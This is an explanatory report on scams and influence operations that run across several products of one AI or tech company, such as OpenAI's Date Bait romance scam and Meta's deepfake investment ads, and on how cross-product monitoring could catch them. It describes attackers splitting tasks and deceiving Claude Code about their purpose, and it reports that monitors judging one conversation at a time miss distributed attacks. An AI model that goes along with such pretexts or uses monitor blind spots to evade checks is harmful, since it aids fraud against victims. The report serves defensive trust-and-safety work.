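# Misuse that runs through several of one company's products, and how to detect it

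## What a harm funnel is and why separate reviews can miss it

Large technology companies now offer several AI products, which may include an advertising system, a public chat assistant, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks such as building a website) and an API (an interface that lets outside developers use the company's models in their own software). Each product tends to have its own safety check. People who run scams, influence campaigns or cyberattacks can use several of these products in turn, so each check covers only part of what they are doing.

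In an invented example, some fraudsters open four accounts at one such company under four different names. Their advertiser account buys an ad for a six-week investing course. The ad links to a course page with a chat window, where "Daniel", a tutor persona that their developer account runs on the API, asks visitors how much they have saved and what they hope to earn. Daniel sends the keen ones to a "student adviser" on a messaging app. The adviser does not speak the students' language and uses a third account to translate everything with the company's chat assistant, including a message that places in a non-existent student fund close on Friday. That message links to a payment page, which the company's agent built that morning for the fourth account. Of the 200,000 people who see the ad, 4,000 click on it, 600 talk to Daniel, 90 reach the adviser and 25 pay.

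| Product | What its review covers | Why the review could pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The ad, the advertiser's details, the course page | Investing courses are lawful, and this ad promises no returns |
| API | Daniel's instructions and replies | Honest coaching and sales bots also ask about goals and budgets |
| Chat assistant | Short texts about fees and deadlines, to translate | Shops, schools and travel agents translate the same sort of text |
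| Agent | A request for a page with a form and a payment button | Any small business might ask for one |

The ad could even comply with the rules, since the *Ad policies* of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, leave room for finance courses that don't offer financial services.

The ad offers lessons, but the payment page takes deposits for a fund, and this mismatch reveals the scheme. Neither record is odd by itself, since schools advertise lessons and funds take deposits. But an analyst who knew that the same people were behind both would ask why neither the ad nor the course page mentions the fund.

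### The terms

A *harm funnel* is a chain of steps that leads from first contact to harm, with fewer targets left at each step (here, from 200,000 down to 25). OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) already uses the phrase "top of the funnel" for the point where scammers first reach their victims. A *stage* is one step of the funnel, carried out in one product. A *handoff* is the link, code, file or message that carries a target or a piece of work from one stage to the next, such as the link in the ad or Daniel's referral to the adviser.

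The *operator* is the person or group running the funnel, who may hold many accounts. A *campaign* is everything one operator does towards one harmful goal, across accounts and products.

A *stage review* is the safety check that one product applies to its own content or accounts, while *cross-product monitoring* assesses activity from several products together. Both rely on *signals*, which are observations that count as evidence for or against misuse but don't settle the question. The advertiser account's age of three days is a signal, and so is the Friday deadline. *Linking* means deciding that accounts or events in different products belong to the same operator, perhaps because two accounts paid with the same card. A *stateful monitor* uses a record of earlier activity to assess the current request. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and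 colleagues (2026) built one whose record spans many users' accounts.

The remaining terms are measures, and one set of made-up figures illustrates most of them. Suppose the company has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to operators of harmful campaigns.

The *base rate* is the share of all accounts or events that are harmful. Here it is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%.

The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless accounts or events that a monitor flags. A monitor with a rate of 1% would flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless accounts.

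*Precision* is the share of flagged accounts or events that are harmful. If the same monitor also flags 40 of the 100 harmful accounts, 40 of its 10,039 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.4%. That is roughly one harmful account per 250 flags, which rules out banning people on a flag alone. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags and raise precision to about 29%.

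Brown and colleagues count the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something. Counting by conversation matters because even at a rate of 1%, a customer who holds 200 conversations a year would have about an 87% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent, which they probably aren't quite.

*Campaign recall* is the share of harmful campaigns in which the monitor catches at least one step. If the 100 harmful accounts belong to 20 campaigns, and the 40 flagged accounts belong to 15 of them, campaign recall is 75%, even though the monitor missed 60 of the accounts. The measure is generous because a campaign counts as caught even if the company takes down only one ad and everything else keeps running.

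*Time to detection* is the number of harmful steps, or the amount of time, before the monitor catches a campaign. Brown and colleagues count the attacker's turns before the monitor first flags a harmful one. A campaign flagged on its first harmful turn scores zero, and a missed campaign scores its full length. Three campaigns of 40 turns each, one flagged at once, one after 12 turns and one never, would score 0, 12 and 40, for an average of about 17. For fraud, the number of victims is a more useful measure, because 20 people have already lost money if a monitor flags the invented funnel after the twentieth payment.

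### Why the reviews are separate

The separation has ordinary causes, and OpenAI's public documents show most of them in one company.

Each product has a different kind of customer. An advertiser is a business, and it may come through an agency. OpenAI's advertising terms require agencies to check that each advertiser legally exists, holds any licence it needs and is not under sanctions. Some of the evidence about who an advertiser is may therefore sit with an outside firm, which must share information about its checks if OpenAI asks. A developer on the API has its own end users, such as the people who talk to Daniel, and the AI company may never deal with them directly. The adviser is an ordinary user with a chat account.

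Different customers get different rules. OpenAI, for example, has general usage policies, rules for ads, and *Commerce policies* for merchants and product listings. Reviewers therefore look for different problems. An ad reviewer checks whether an ad misleads, while someone reviewing API traffic checks whether the model is producing forbidden material. Neither has any particular reason to check whether the advertiser and the developer are the same person.

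Data stores and retention periods differ too. OpenAI tells API developers that it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer where the law requires it or where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, and then become responsible for their own users' compliance. OpenAI also offers some of them automated safety checks without ordinary retention. Even the default period is a problem for a slow funnel. If Daniel talks to a student on 1 March and the payment page goes up on 10 April, the record of the first conversation may be gone before anyone has a reason to look for it.

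Companies also make promises about privacy. When OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it told users that advertisers would have no access to their chats, chat history or personal details, and would get only aggregate figures such as views and clicks. The same announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), says that OpenAI chooses ads by matching them with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. The promise therefore limits what advertisers receive, but OpenAI already uses ad data and chat data together internally to choose relevant ads. Whether safety staff may make a similar comparison is a separate question of law and policy.

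Some of the barriers between products protect users. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI executive Assad Awan described the ads as visually and technically separate from the model's answers. This separation helps keep advertisers' money from shaping the answers. It may also mean that when a student asks the assistant whether the course is sound, the assistant has no record of the ad that led the student to it.

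There is little public evidence on how companies organise their trust and safety teams. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, from a professional association for trust and safety staff, notes that these teams' goals and missions differ from company to company, so there is no standard arrangement. Dividing the work makes sense because a person who knows ad fraud well may know little about malware. Even a single product can need several kinds of review. Alex Stamos's Stanford course slides, *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*, use "surface" to mean a technical entry point to a system, and list public profiles, private groups, live video and private messaging as surfaces of Facebook.

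Stage reviews are still useful because they are quick, can apply rules that fit the product, and let fewer employees look at any one person's data. A company that wants cross-product monitoring has to add it to these reviews, which somewhat increases how many employees can see each person's data.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Sometimes an operator splits a task within one product. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks. They also told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm. Because all the requests went to Anthropic's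 model, the company could in principle see everything the attackers asked it to do. Its investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

In laboratory tests, this kind of splitting defeats monitors that judge one conversation at a time. Brown and colleagues gave a monitor simulated attacks on hard cybersecurity exercises. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly all the attacks that an operator had split up within a single conversation, but only 20% of those spread over separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse across sessions, notes that most work on AI abuse detection still assumes an attacker stays within one session.

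The invented investment course is an example of a chain across one company's products. NAAG's *Investment Scams on Facebook/WhatsApp* (2025), a letter to Meta from US state attorneys general, describes a real one. Facebook ads showed well-known investors and offered membership of an investment group. Clicking an ad led to a prompt to download WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, and join the group. There, impostors urged members to buy thinly traded penny stocks, then sold their own holdings at the inflated price. The share purchases took place outside Meta's products, but Meta ran both the ad and the messaging service, so it could in principle connect them. However, owning two products does not guarantee that a company can read what passes through both, or that it has kept the records.

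When a chain runs across several companies, none of them can see all of it. In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a Cambodia-based network had used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, and that the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. Better monitoring of its own products might have helped OpenAI find the network sooner, but could not have given it the other companies' records. Katia Potapov of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, warns AI companies in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that their platform may be one step in a workflow they cannot see.

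Real campaigns mix these cases. The romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" used two OpenAI products, through ChatGPT accounts and an API customer, along with social media ads and Telegram. A company monitoring its own products can then see only part of the funnel, but that may still be enough to stop the campaign.

Testing each part separately in advance does not rule out harm from the combination either. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found this for models tested one at a time in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*.

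### Two questions to ask of any case

It is tempting to treat every multi-product scam as proof that a company needs cross-product monitoring. Two questions help to check that.

The stages of a harm funnel don't always look harmless on their own. In the Meta case, the ads showed the faces of investors who had no connection with the groups, and a stricter ad review could have caught that deception without any knowledge of WhatsApp. The attorneys general seem to have seen it this way, since the remedies they named were more checks on advertisers and human review of ads before they run. The espionage campaign is less clear-cut. Its tasks looked innocent one by one, but at its peak it made thousands of requests, often several a second, and that pace is visible in a single product's logs. Other stages really can look harmless, at least to a filter that reads one message at a time. Potapov points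 to coercion and grooming that never trigger a content filter because no single message crosses a line.

Joining the evidence would probably have changed the decision about the invented course. Instead of passing four separate reviews, the case would have been referred once to a human analyst, who could have asked the advertiser about the fund. An immediate ban would have been harder to justify, because an honest school that also runs a licensed fund, with separate accounts for its marketing staff and its web developer, could produce much the same evidence.

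## How a scam moves from an advertisement to a chat to a payment

The invented course follows the same order as most of the scams OpenAI has caught on its own products. In *Scam operations* (2025), the company divides them into a *ping* (the first contact), a *zing* (an attempt to stir up strong emotion, such as enthusiasm or panic) and a *sting* (taking money or valuable information). In the course, the ad is the ping, the adviser's Friday deadline is part of the zing, and the payment page is the sting.

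These words describe scammers' tasks, which don't correspond one-to-one with products. A single text message that offers high pay for little work is both a ping and a zing. One zing can also take place across a chatbot, a messaging app and a fake website. So a company can't reliably divide the work by assigning pings to its ads team and zings to its API team.

The scheme also leaves out what scammers do before the first contact and after the payment. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a longer version with five stages: scammers organise people, devices and payment accounts; prepare online accounts and web domains; engage the target; take the money; and clean up by laundering it and recycling what they can. The ping and the zing both fall under engaging the target. Preparation matters for monitoring because it can leave evidence before anyone receives a message. Meta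 removed more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them dormant and created in Pakistan, partly because their Hindi names seemed to be generated by software, in combinations a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. Meta thinks someone was storing the accounts for later scams, but it can't tell whether the people who made them also planned to use them.

### Operation "Date Bait"

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer behind a romance scam aimed at men in Indonesia. It judged that the operators were very likely in Cambodia.

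The scammers first used ChatGPT to make a logo and write promotional text for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service. They ran the text as paid ads on social media, with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads linked to an AI chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent the target to Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code.

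On Telegram, human staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automation that ran on OpenAI's API. OpenAI does not state whether its API also ran the first receptionist, though that seems likely. The conversation became more romantic and more explicit, and the receptionist invited the target to join a dating site called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he found profiles of "available girls" and a feed of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on finishing "missions" and winning prizes.

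The receptionist then passed him to a "mentor", a staff member who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete missions of his own. Each mission cost more than the last. He might buy a "VIP card", then pay to support his "chosen girl" in a competition, then pay a hotel deposit. He made these payments by bank transfer or from a digital wallet.

The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". To get it, they invented fees, such as a "verification deposit" or a "compensation settlement". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data processing error that had never happened. Messages that staff pasted into ChatGPT suggest that the scammers blocked a victim on Telegram once he had paid as much as he could, and marked the case as closed.

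Victims of this kind of fraud often pay gradually. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each in 2025, the most of its eight scam types, and that criminals usually ask for smaller amounts at first. Detecting such a scam after the second or third payment is late, but it can still prevent most of the loss.

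OpenAI described what the operators did, and not what any reviewer saw, so much of the table below is inference.

| Step and place | What a reviewer there could see | Why it might pass | Trace it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad text, ChatGPT | Requests for promotional copy and a logo | Small businesses ask for these all the time | The name "Klub Romantis" and the wording of the ads |
| Paid ads, social media | The ad, its keywords, the advertiser's account, the linked chatbot | Dating services advertise lawfully, though an escort service could break a platform's rules | The advertiser's payment details and the link |
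| Receptionist, probably the API | The persona's instructions and replies | Companion bots flirt and booking bots offer menus | The tracking link and promo code |
| Conversation, Telegram | The accounts, and perhaps the messages | Much of it resembles courtship | Usernames and arrivals through the tracking link |
| Mentor's messages, ChatGPT | Texts about missions, cards and deposits, to write or translate | Clubs charge for membership and hotels take deposits | Rising demands, repeated with one target after another |
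| Payments, bank or wallet | Transfers that the customer approved | The early ones are smaller and the customer wants to make them | The recipient's account |
| Staff reports, ChatGPT | Each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned, a "kill" value | Hard to justify, unless software took them for sales reports | A list of victims with the amount planned for each |

The scammers used the tracking link and promo code to follow each man from one stage to the next, so they could tell which ad had brought him in. A monitor has to make a similar connection. Meta found coded strings in posts from a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. Meta believes the operators used the strings to track campaigns, much as ordinary marketers do. Operators can change such codes often, but if they stop using them, they can no longer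 track which posts or ads attract victims.

### Whether the evidence was scattered or unread

The staff reports weaken Date Bait as an argument for cross-product monitoring, because they were all in ChatGPT and an analyst could have recognized the scam from one of the daily reports without seeing the ad. Every day the scammers had ChatGPT produce a report that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to track the performance of a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". A few users asked it for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

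In OpenAI's defence, software that scans millions of conversations could easily mistake a scam report for a sales team's weekly report, which also lists names, the staff responsible, the status of each case and the money expected. The reports also come late in the scam, because staff can't list targets until the ads have brought some in. OpenAI has not published what first alerted it to the network or how long the accounts had been active by then. It may have read the reports promptly and used them to find everything else.

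Still, any failure here was probably in reading the records, not in joining them across products. Joining them helps more with finding the rest of the operation. The receptionist bot alone might have looked like a risqué booking service, but the operators had asked ChatGPT how to connect their software to OpenAI's API, and that request could have pointed an investigator towards the API customer. Banning only the ChatGPT accounts might have left the bot running.

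The stages of Operation "False Witness", which OpenAI described alongside Date Bait, were even easier to connect. This recovery scam offered to get money back for people who had already lost some to fraud. The operators, again very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write content for at least six fake law firms, and some of it appeared in social media posts and online ads. One of their websites imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and its "file a complaint" button opened a Telegram chat with a fake official. To win trust, the fake lawyers told targets that they worked under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then asked for a 15% service fee, account deposits and consultation fees, all in advance.

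Anyone who read the messages to one target in order would have seen that contradiction, because ChatGPT had drafted the promise and at least some of the payment instructions. The operators also used it to make a New York State Bar Association membership card and false attorney registration records. Honest lawyers don't need to generate these because they get them from the bar. Translation was the most common use, though, and most of those requests may well have looked innocent.

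An AI company can sometimes see signs of a scam that the victim can't. One Cambodian operation that OpenAI investigated had sent a scam text message to an OpenAI investigator. People who followed the invitation joined a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as the expert, and the others posed as investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. ChatGPT's records therefore showed one user writing for all the accounts, which a newcomer to the group would have taken for separate people who agreed with each other.

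Evidence from one product is hard to interpret because many of the people who paste scam messages into ChatGPT are potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. At a ratio of three to one, a monitor that flagged every conversation containing a scam message would have a precision of about 25%, and most of its flags would fall on people trying to protect themselves. Its flags therefore have to depend on what the user wants done with the message. For example, a user is probably a target if they ask whether the message is genuine, but probably not if they ask for it in four languages.

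Scammers also check their ads against a platform's rules before submitting them for review. A likely Nigerian operation in the same OpenAI report wanted to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media ads. It gave ChatGPT a platform's public terms of service and asked whether its proposed ads complied. A reviewer at OpenAI can infer little from that request, since honest advertisers ask the same thing, but checking the ads this way makes the platform's own review less likely to find a violation.

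#### The Poipet network

The scam network described in OpenAI's July 2026 report suggests that separate records are only part of the problem. OpenAI places the network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city widely reported to have scam compounds. Its members ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time and combined them. For example, a dating persona might build trust and then bring up cryptocurrency or gold trading. The scammers used ChatGPT to produce images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, and asked victims for screenshots as proof of payment.

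As at Date Bait, managers also used ChatGPT. Users kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI warns that people who run such scams may themselves be victims of trafficking.

The investigation started with a lead from WhatsApp, even though ChatGPT's own records contained forged documents, scam scripts and what looked like the accounts of a forced-labour operation. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had already flagged some of the user accounts individually. If it had not, the lead made up for a weakness in how OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT's records, and connecting them to its other products would not obviously have fixed that. The mixture of scams may have made the operation harder to detect, because a team that sorts cases by type could have put one operator's romance, gambling and fake police scams in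 three different queues, even though all the activity was in one product.

### Chains inside Meta

Meta owns social networks, a messaging service and an advertising system, so a scammer can run much of a scam without leaving its products. In April 2025 Instagram users saw video ads with a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of Abby Joseph Cohen, formerly chief investment strategist at Goldman Sachs, offering the names of three undervalued technology stocks to anyone who joined her group. Edwards (2025), in *Goldman Sachs execs’ images used in deepfake video campaign on Instagram*, reported that similar ads imitated David Kostin, also of Goldman Sachs, and Michael Hewson, a former analyst at the broker CMC Markets.

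Edwards, an editor at *Fortune*, joined the WhatsApp group. An administrator, using a real firm's name without its knowledge, invited the members to an "investment feast" the next morning. Edwards then wrote to the recruiter and asked why the ads were fake. The recruiter insisted that Cohen was a partner, recommended buying shares in SoFi Technologies at $11.50, and promised to say when to sell.

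Meta told *Fortune* that it had removed the ads, but by Edwards's account this did not deter the people behind the group. Once Meta had decided that the ads were fraudulent, it had good reason to suspect the WhatsApp group they led to, and it could have traced the ads to the group without reading any messages. Edwards doesn't report whether Meta later closed the group.

The route matches the one in the state attorneys general's letter to Meta, although the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* warns that scammers may push people to Telegram instead of WhatsApp. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Warns Pennsylvanians to Beware of Investment Scams* adds that the move lets scammers work out of reach of the platform's moderators. That is plainly true of a move to Telegram, but scammers who move from Instagram to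 WhatsApp are still using a Meta product, although encryption limits what Meta can read there. Whether Meta is willing to act is a separate question, and *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) addresses it by relaying Reuters reporting on internal documents about scam ads.

On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, spam accounts had been replying to popular posts for more than a year with a nonsensical phrase and a blurry screenshot of a fake newspaper story. The story described a giveaway by the YouTuber Mr Beast, and the screenshot included a website address. In July 2026, Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* traced the posts to a network studied by Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox. He had found more than 10,000 fake cryptocurrency casinos run by the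 same person or group. An Engadget reporter entered a promo code from one of the screenshots and "won" $3,000, which the site offered to pay out in exchange for a card number or a wallet address. According to Edwards, such sites usually go on to show false returns and ask for deposits.

To reach the scam's website, a person has to read a web address off a picture and type it in, so there is no link for a scanner to check. He thinks the scammers started doing this because platforms were catching their links too quickly. But the evidence within one product was again enough, in principle, to detect the scam, since software can read text in images and users had been joking about the spam for months. Mark Beare of Malwarebytes, another security company, told Engadget that Meta has very good detection models but hadn't made this a priority. Meta did not comment before publication.

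The casino network may have used a second Meta product. Many of its newer sites carried the Meta Pixel, code that Facebook advertisers use to track what visitors do on their websites. The Infoblox researcher is confident that the operators were spending heavily on ads, though he inferred this from the code and did not see any bills. If he is right, Meta could look for an advertiser account behind each pixel and compare the casinos' addresses with the ones in the Threads pictures.

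Meta's work in Taiwan is probably the best example of detecting a scam chain made of harmless-looking pieces. Scammers there imitated the parcel-delivery services of well-known convenience stores. They ran pages that posted shopping deals and collected followers, and only later sent the scam link in private messages. A reviewer who looked at a page would have found nothing wrong with it. Meta started with records of newly registered domains and picked out those that resembled the stores' names before the scammers had used them on its platforms. It then searched its products for content that led to these domains and found thousands more accounts and other assets on Threads, Instagram and Facebook. It blocked more than 10,000 domains in all. Meta reported these results itself and gave no figure for what the search missed, but the case shows that a shared domain can connect pages that no content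 review would have questioned.

### How many people lose money, and where it starts

Most of the figures for victims and income in the OpenAI cases come from the scammers themselves. OpenAI could see what they typed and uploaded, what the models produced, and in some cases the resulting ads and websites. In Date Bait, the scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Staff may exaggerate to please a supervisor, and a "kill" value is only the payment a scammer hopes to receive. OpenAI's account is not entirely consistent, because early on it says the operation was "likely" defrauding hundreds of victims a month. That is a stronger claim than dealing with hundreds of targets, since many people who talk to a scammer never pay.

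In the False Witness and Poipet network cases, scammers mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm those losses either. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms issued public warnings about False Witness, which gives that case some outside support. How much the Poipet network took in total is unknown.

The Meta cases have firmer numbers, but not for how many people lost money or how much they lost. Edwards observed the ads, the group and a share tip, but did not report on anyone who had lost money. Threads' own counters showed nearly a million views in 30 days for a handful of the spam accounts, while many of the casino sites had very little traffic. Nobody has published a figure for deposits. Meta's totals for removed accounts measure its enforcement, not how many people the accounts harmed.

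Banks are better placed to count losses, and Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a scammer persuades someone to make a bank transfer. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024) covers the 14 largest banking groups, whose customers lost £341 million to this fraud in 2023. According to victims, 54% of cases started on Meta's platforms, but these accounted for only 18% of losses. Phone calls and texts started 12% of cases and accounted for 31% of losses. Many of the Meta cases were purchase scams, in which people pay fairly small sums for goods that never arrive.

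Investment scams are closer to the invented course. Meta's platforms were the reported starting point for 41% of cases (19% Instagram, 11% Facebook and 11% WhatsApp) and 14% of the losses. Banks recorded no starting point for another 16% of cases, which accounted for 26% of the losses. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) mainly compares banks and payment firms. It gives some totals by scam type but no figures by platform.

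UK Finance has newer data, though by sector and not by company.

| Where the scam began | Cases, 2022 | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2022 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 78% | 66% | 36% | 32% |
| Telecommunications | 18% | 17% | 45% | 28% |
| Email | 2% | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Other | 1% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Unknown | 1% | 11% | 4% | 24% |

The share of scams with an unknown origin has grown a great deal, and excluding them weakens the evidence that online platforms are becoming less important. Among cases with a known origin, the online share fell only from about 79% to 74%. Among losses with a known origin, it rose from about 38% to 42%. We don't know whether the cases with an unknown origin resemble the others.

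Scams that move between products are especially hard to capture in these statistics, which depend on what victims tell their banks. The Payment Systems Regulator warns that victims sometimes name the place where they were persuaded rather than where they were first contacted. A person who saw an ad on Instagram and lost money after weeks in a WhatsApp group could reasonably name either. The regulator's figures count both answers towards Meta, but the banking industry classes WhatsApp as telecommunications, so its figures would count this scam as online only if the victim named Instagram.

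The figures probably omit some of the losses. Members of the share-tip groups buy real shares through their own brokers and never transfer money to the scammer, so a bank would have no obvious reason to record an authorised push payment scam.

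## Influence operations and misuse of agents

An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway opinion or politics. Investigators of a scam can look for a victim, a sum and the account that received the payment, but an influence operation often ends in a post that hardly anyone reads. The people running one still need accounts, false identities, something to publish and a way to reach an audience, so they leave a trail of steps similar to a scammer's.

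Security teams call a model of such steps a *kill chain*, because breaking one link can stop an attack. Separate kill chains already existed for hacking, fraud and influence operations. In *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) proposed a single one for all of them, the *Online Operations Kill Chain*, drawing on the kinds of abuse that Meta's threat intelligence teams regularly deal with. They objected to the separate models because real operations mix different kinds of abuse. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence hacked emails, ran false personas on social media, placed articles in news outlets and leaked stolen material through a third party. An analyst looking only for hacking would have missed much of this operation.

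The model has ten phases. It begins earlier than most models, because even an operator who is only looking up targets has probably already had to get an internet address, an email address and some accounts. The phases are kinds of activity rather than stages. Operators can skip them, and one phase can appear in several products at once.

Nimmo and Hutchins want investigators to use the phases to find the earliest point where they could catch an operation. In their invented example, an operator sets up fake accounts with an unusual email provider, gives them AI-generated faces, and uses them to spam links to state media. Searching for the provider and the faces together might find the next batch of accounts before they post anything.

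### The "Data Center Bandwagon"

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) includes a case in which most of these phases turned up in ChatGPT alone. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably in China, and named their campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". It thinks the users belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

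The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that AI data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about rising prices at a power grid operator's auctions, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the comments and images next to links to real news stories.

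The people running the same group of accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. They also used it to extract usernames from text, format data for spreadsheets, and write and edit their work reports. One report described a plan for Facebook. The team would build believable personas with posts about daily life, have the accounts interact with each other to spread a message, and combine these ordinary posts with Facebook ads, testing different topics and audiences as it went.

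OpenAI did not sort its findings by phase, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Phase | What it covers | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Getting accounts, domains, software or premises | Accounts on several social networks |
| 2. Disguising assets | Making them look genuine | Personas of US-based students, mothers, clerks and investors |
| 3. Gathering information | Researching targets and topics | Requests for information on a Chinese dissident; a study of how Facebook works |
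| 4. Coordinating and planning | Organising the work | Work reports, spreadsheets and login code |
| 5. Testing platform defences | Finding out what a platform will catch | None reported |
| 6. Evading detection | Repeated efforts to avoid notice | VPNs, which hide a user's location; a plan to keep the accounts' activity separate |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posting with no particular audience in mind | None clearly reported |
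| 8. Targeted engagement | Reaching a chosen audience | Hashtags, draft messages to a YouTuber, planned Facebook ads |
| 9. Compromising assets | Taking over other people's accounts or data | None reported |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Surviving takedowns | A plan for backup accounts |

On this reading, seven of the ten phases left some trace in ChatGPT. A filter that checked one request at a time could have missed most of them, because plenty of people complain about electricity bills, and marketing agencies automate logins and tidy spreadsheets. The operators' own work reports are harder to explain innocently, and were probably the best evidence against them, as the daily reports were in Operation "Date Bait".

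The Facebook plan comes closest to misuse that runs across one company's products, though OpenAI doesn't report that the team ever bought an ad. Someone reviewing the ads would have seen a promotion for a lifestyle page, and the posts would have looked like lifestyle content. Meta runs both systems, so it could have checked whether the same people were behind the ads and the network of personas.

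The campaign seems to have reached very few people. OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. The company did not score it on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from Category 1 (the lowest) to Category 6. In the same report, it rated a separate Chinese campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", Category 1; that campaign's posts mostly drew little or no response. OpenAI depends on data centres and so has a stake in the argument about them, but playing down the campaign's reach does not obviously serve that interest.

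### A refused plan and an edited report

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The model refused to help. OpenAI linked the user to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without the model's help.

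The later request would have looked much more ordinary without the earlier one, since many officials want their status reports polished. A refused request is therefore worth keeping as evidence. If a company discards it, or stores it where the reviewer of the user's next request can't find it, the reviewer will judge that request without knowing about the refusal.

The status report also listed the campaign's hashtags, which investigators could search for outside ChatGPT. OpenAI found one of them, a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. Accounts had posted it with memes that OpenAI's models did not appear to have made. Other reports from the same user described what they called "cyber special operations", with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 300 foreign platforms. By the user's account, the teams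 ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. The user mainly used ChatGPT for editing, and OpenAI might not have seen any of this if the user had edited the reports on a local model too.

Most of the posts got little attention. In one update, the user recorded that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of the posts (under 0.3%) had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The most-viewed Takaichi meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views. The user also admitted that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so OpenAI's search probably missed some of the activity.

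But reach is a poor measure of harassment meant to silence one person, which can work even if only the target reads it. The user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account. Operators also claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of another dissident, Jie Lijian, and a news report from the time describes such a rumour. According to the user, some targets posted less or stopped altogether.

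### False fronts

The more successful operations mostly got their material into other people's publications. OpenAI placed two of its other February 2026 cases at the low end of Category 4, meaning they had reached mainstream media. In one of them, "No Bell", a user probably in Russia wrote articles that African news sites published under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that he exists.

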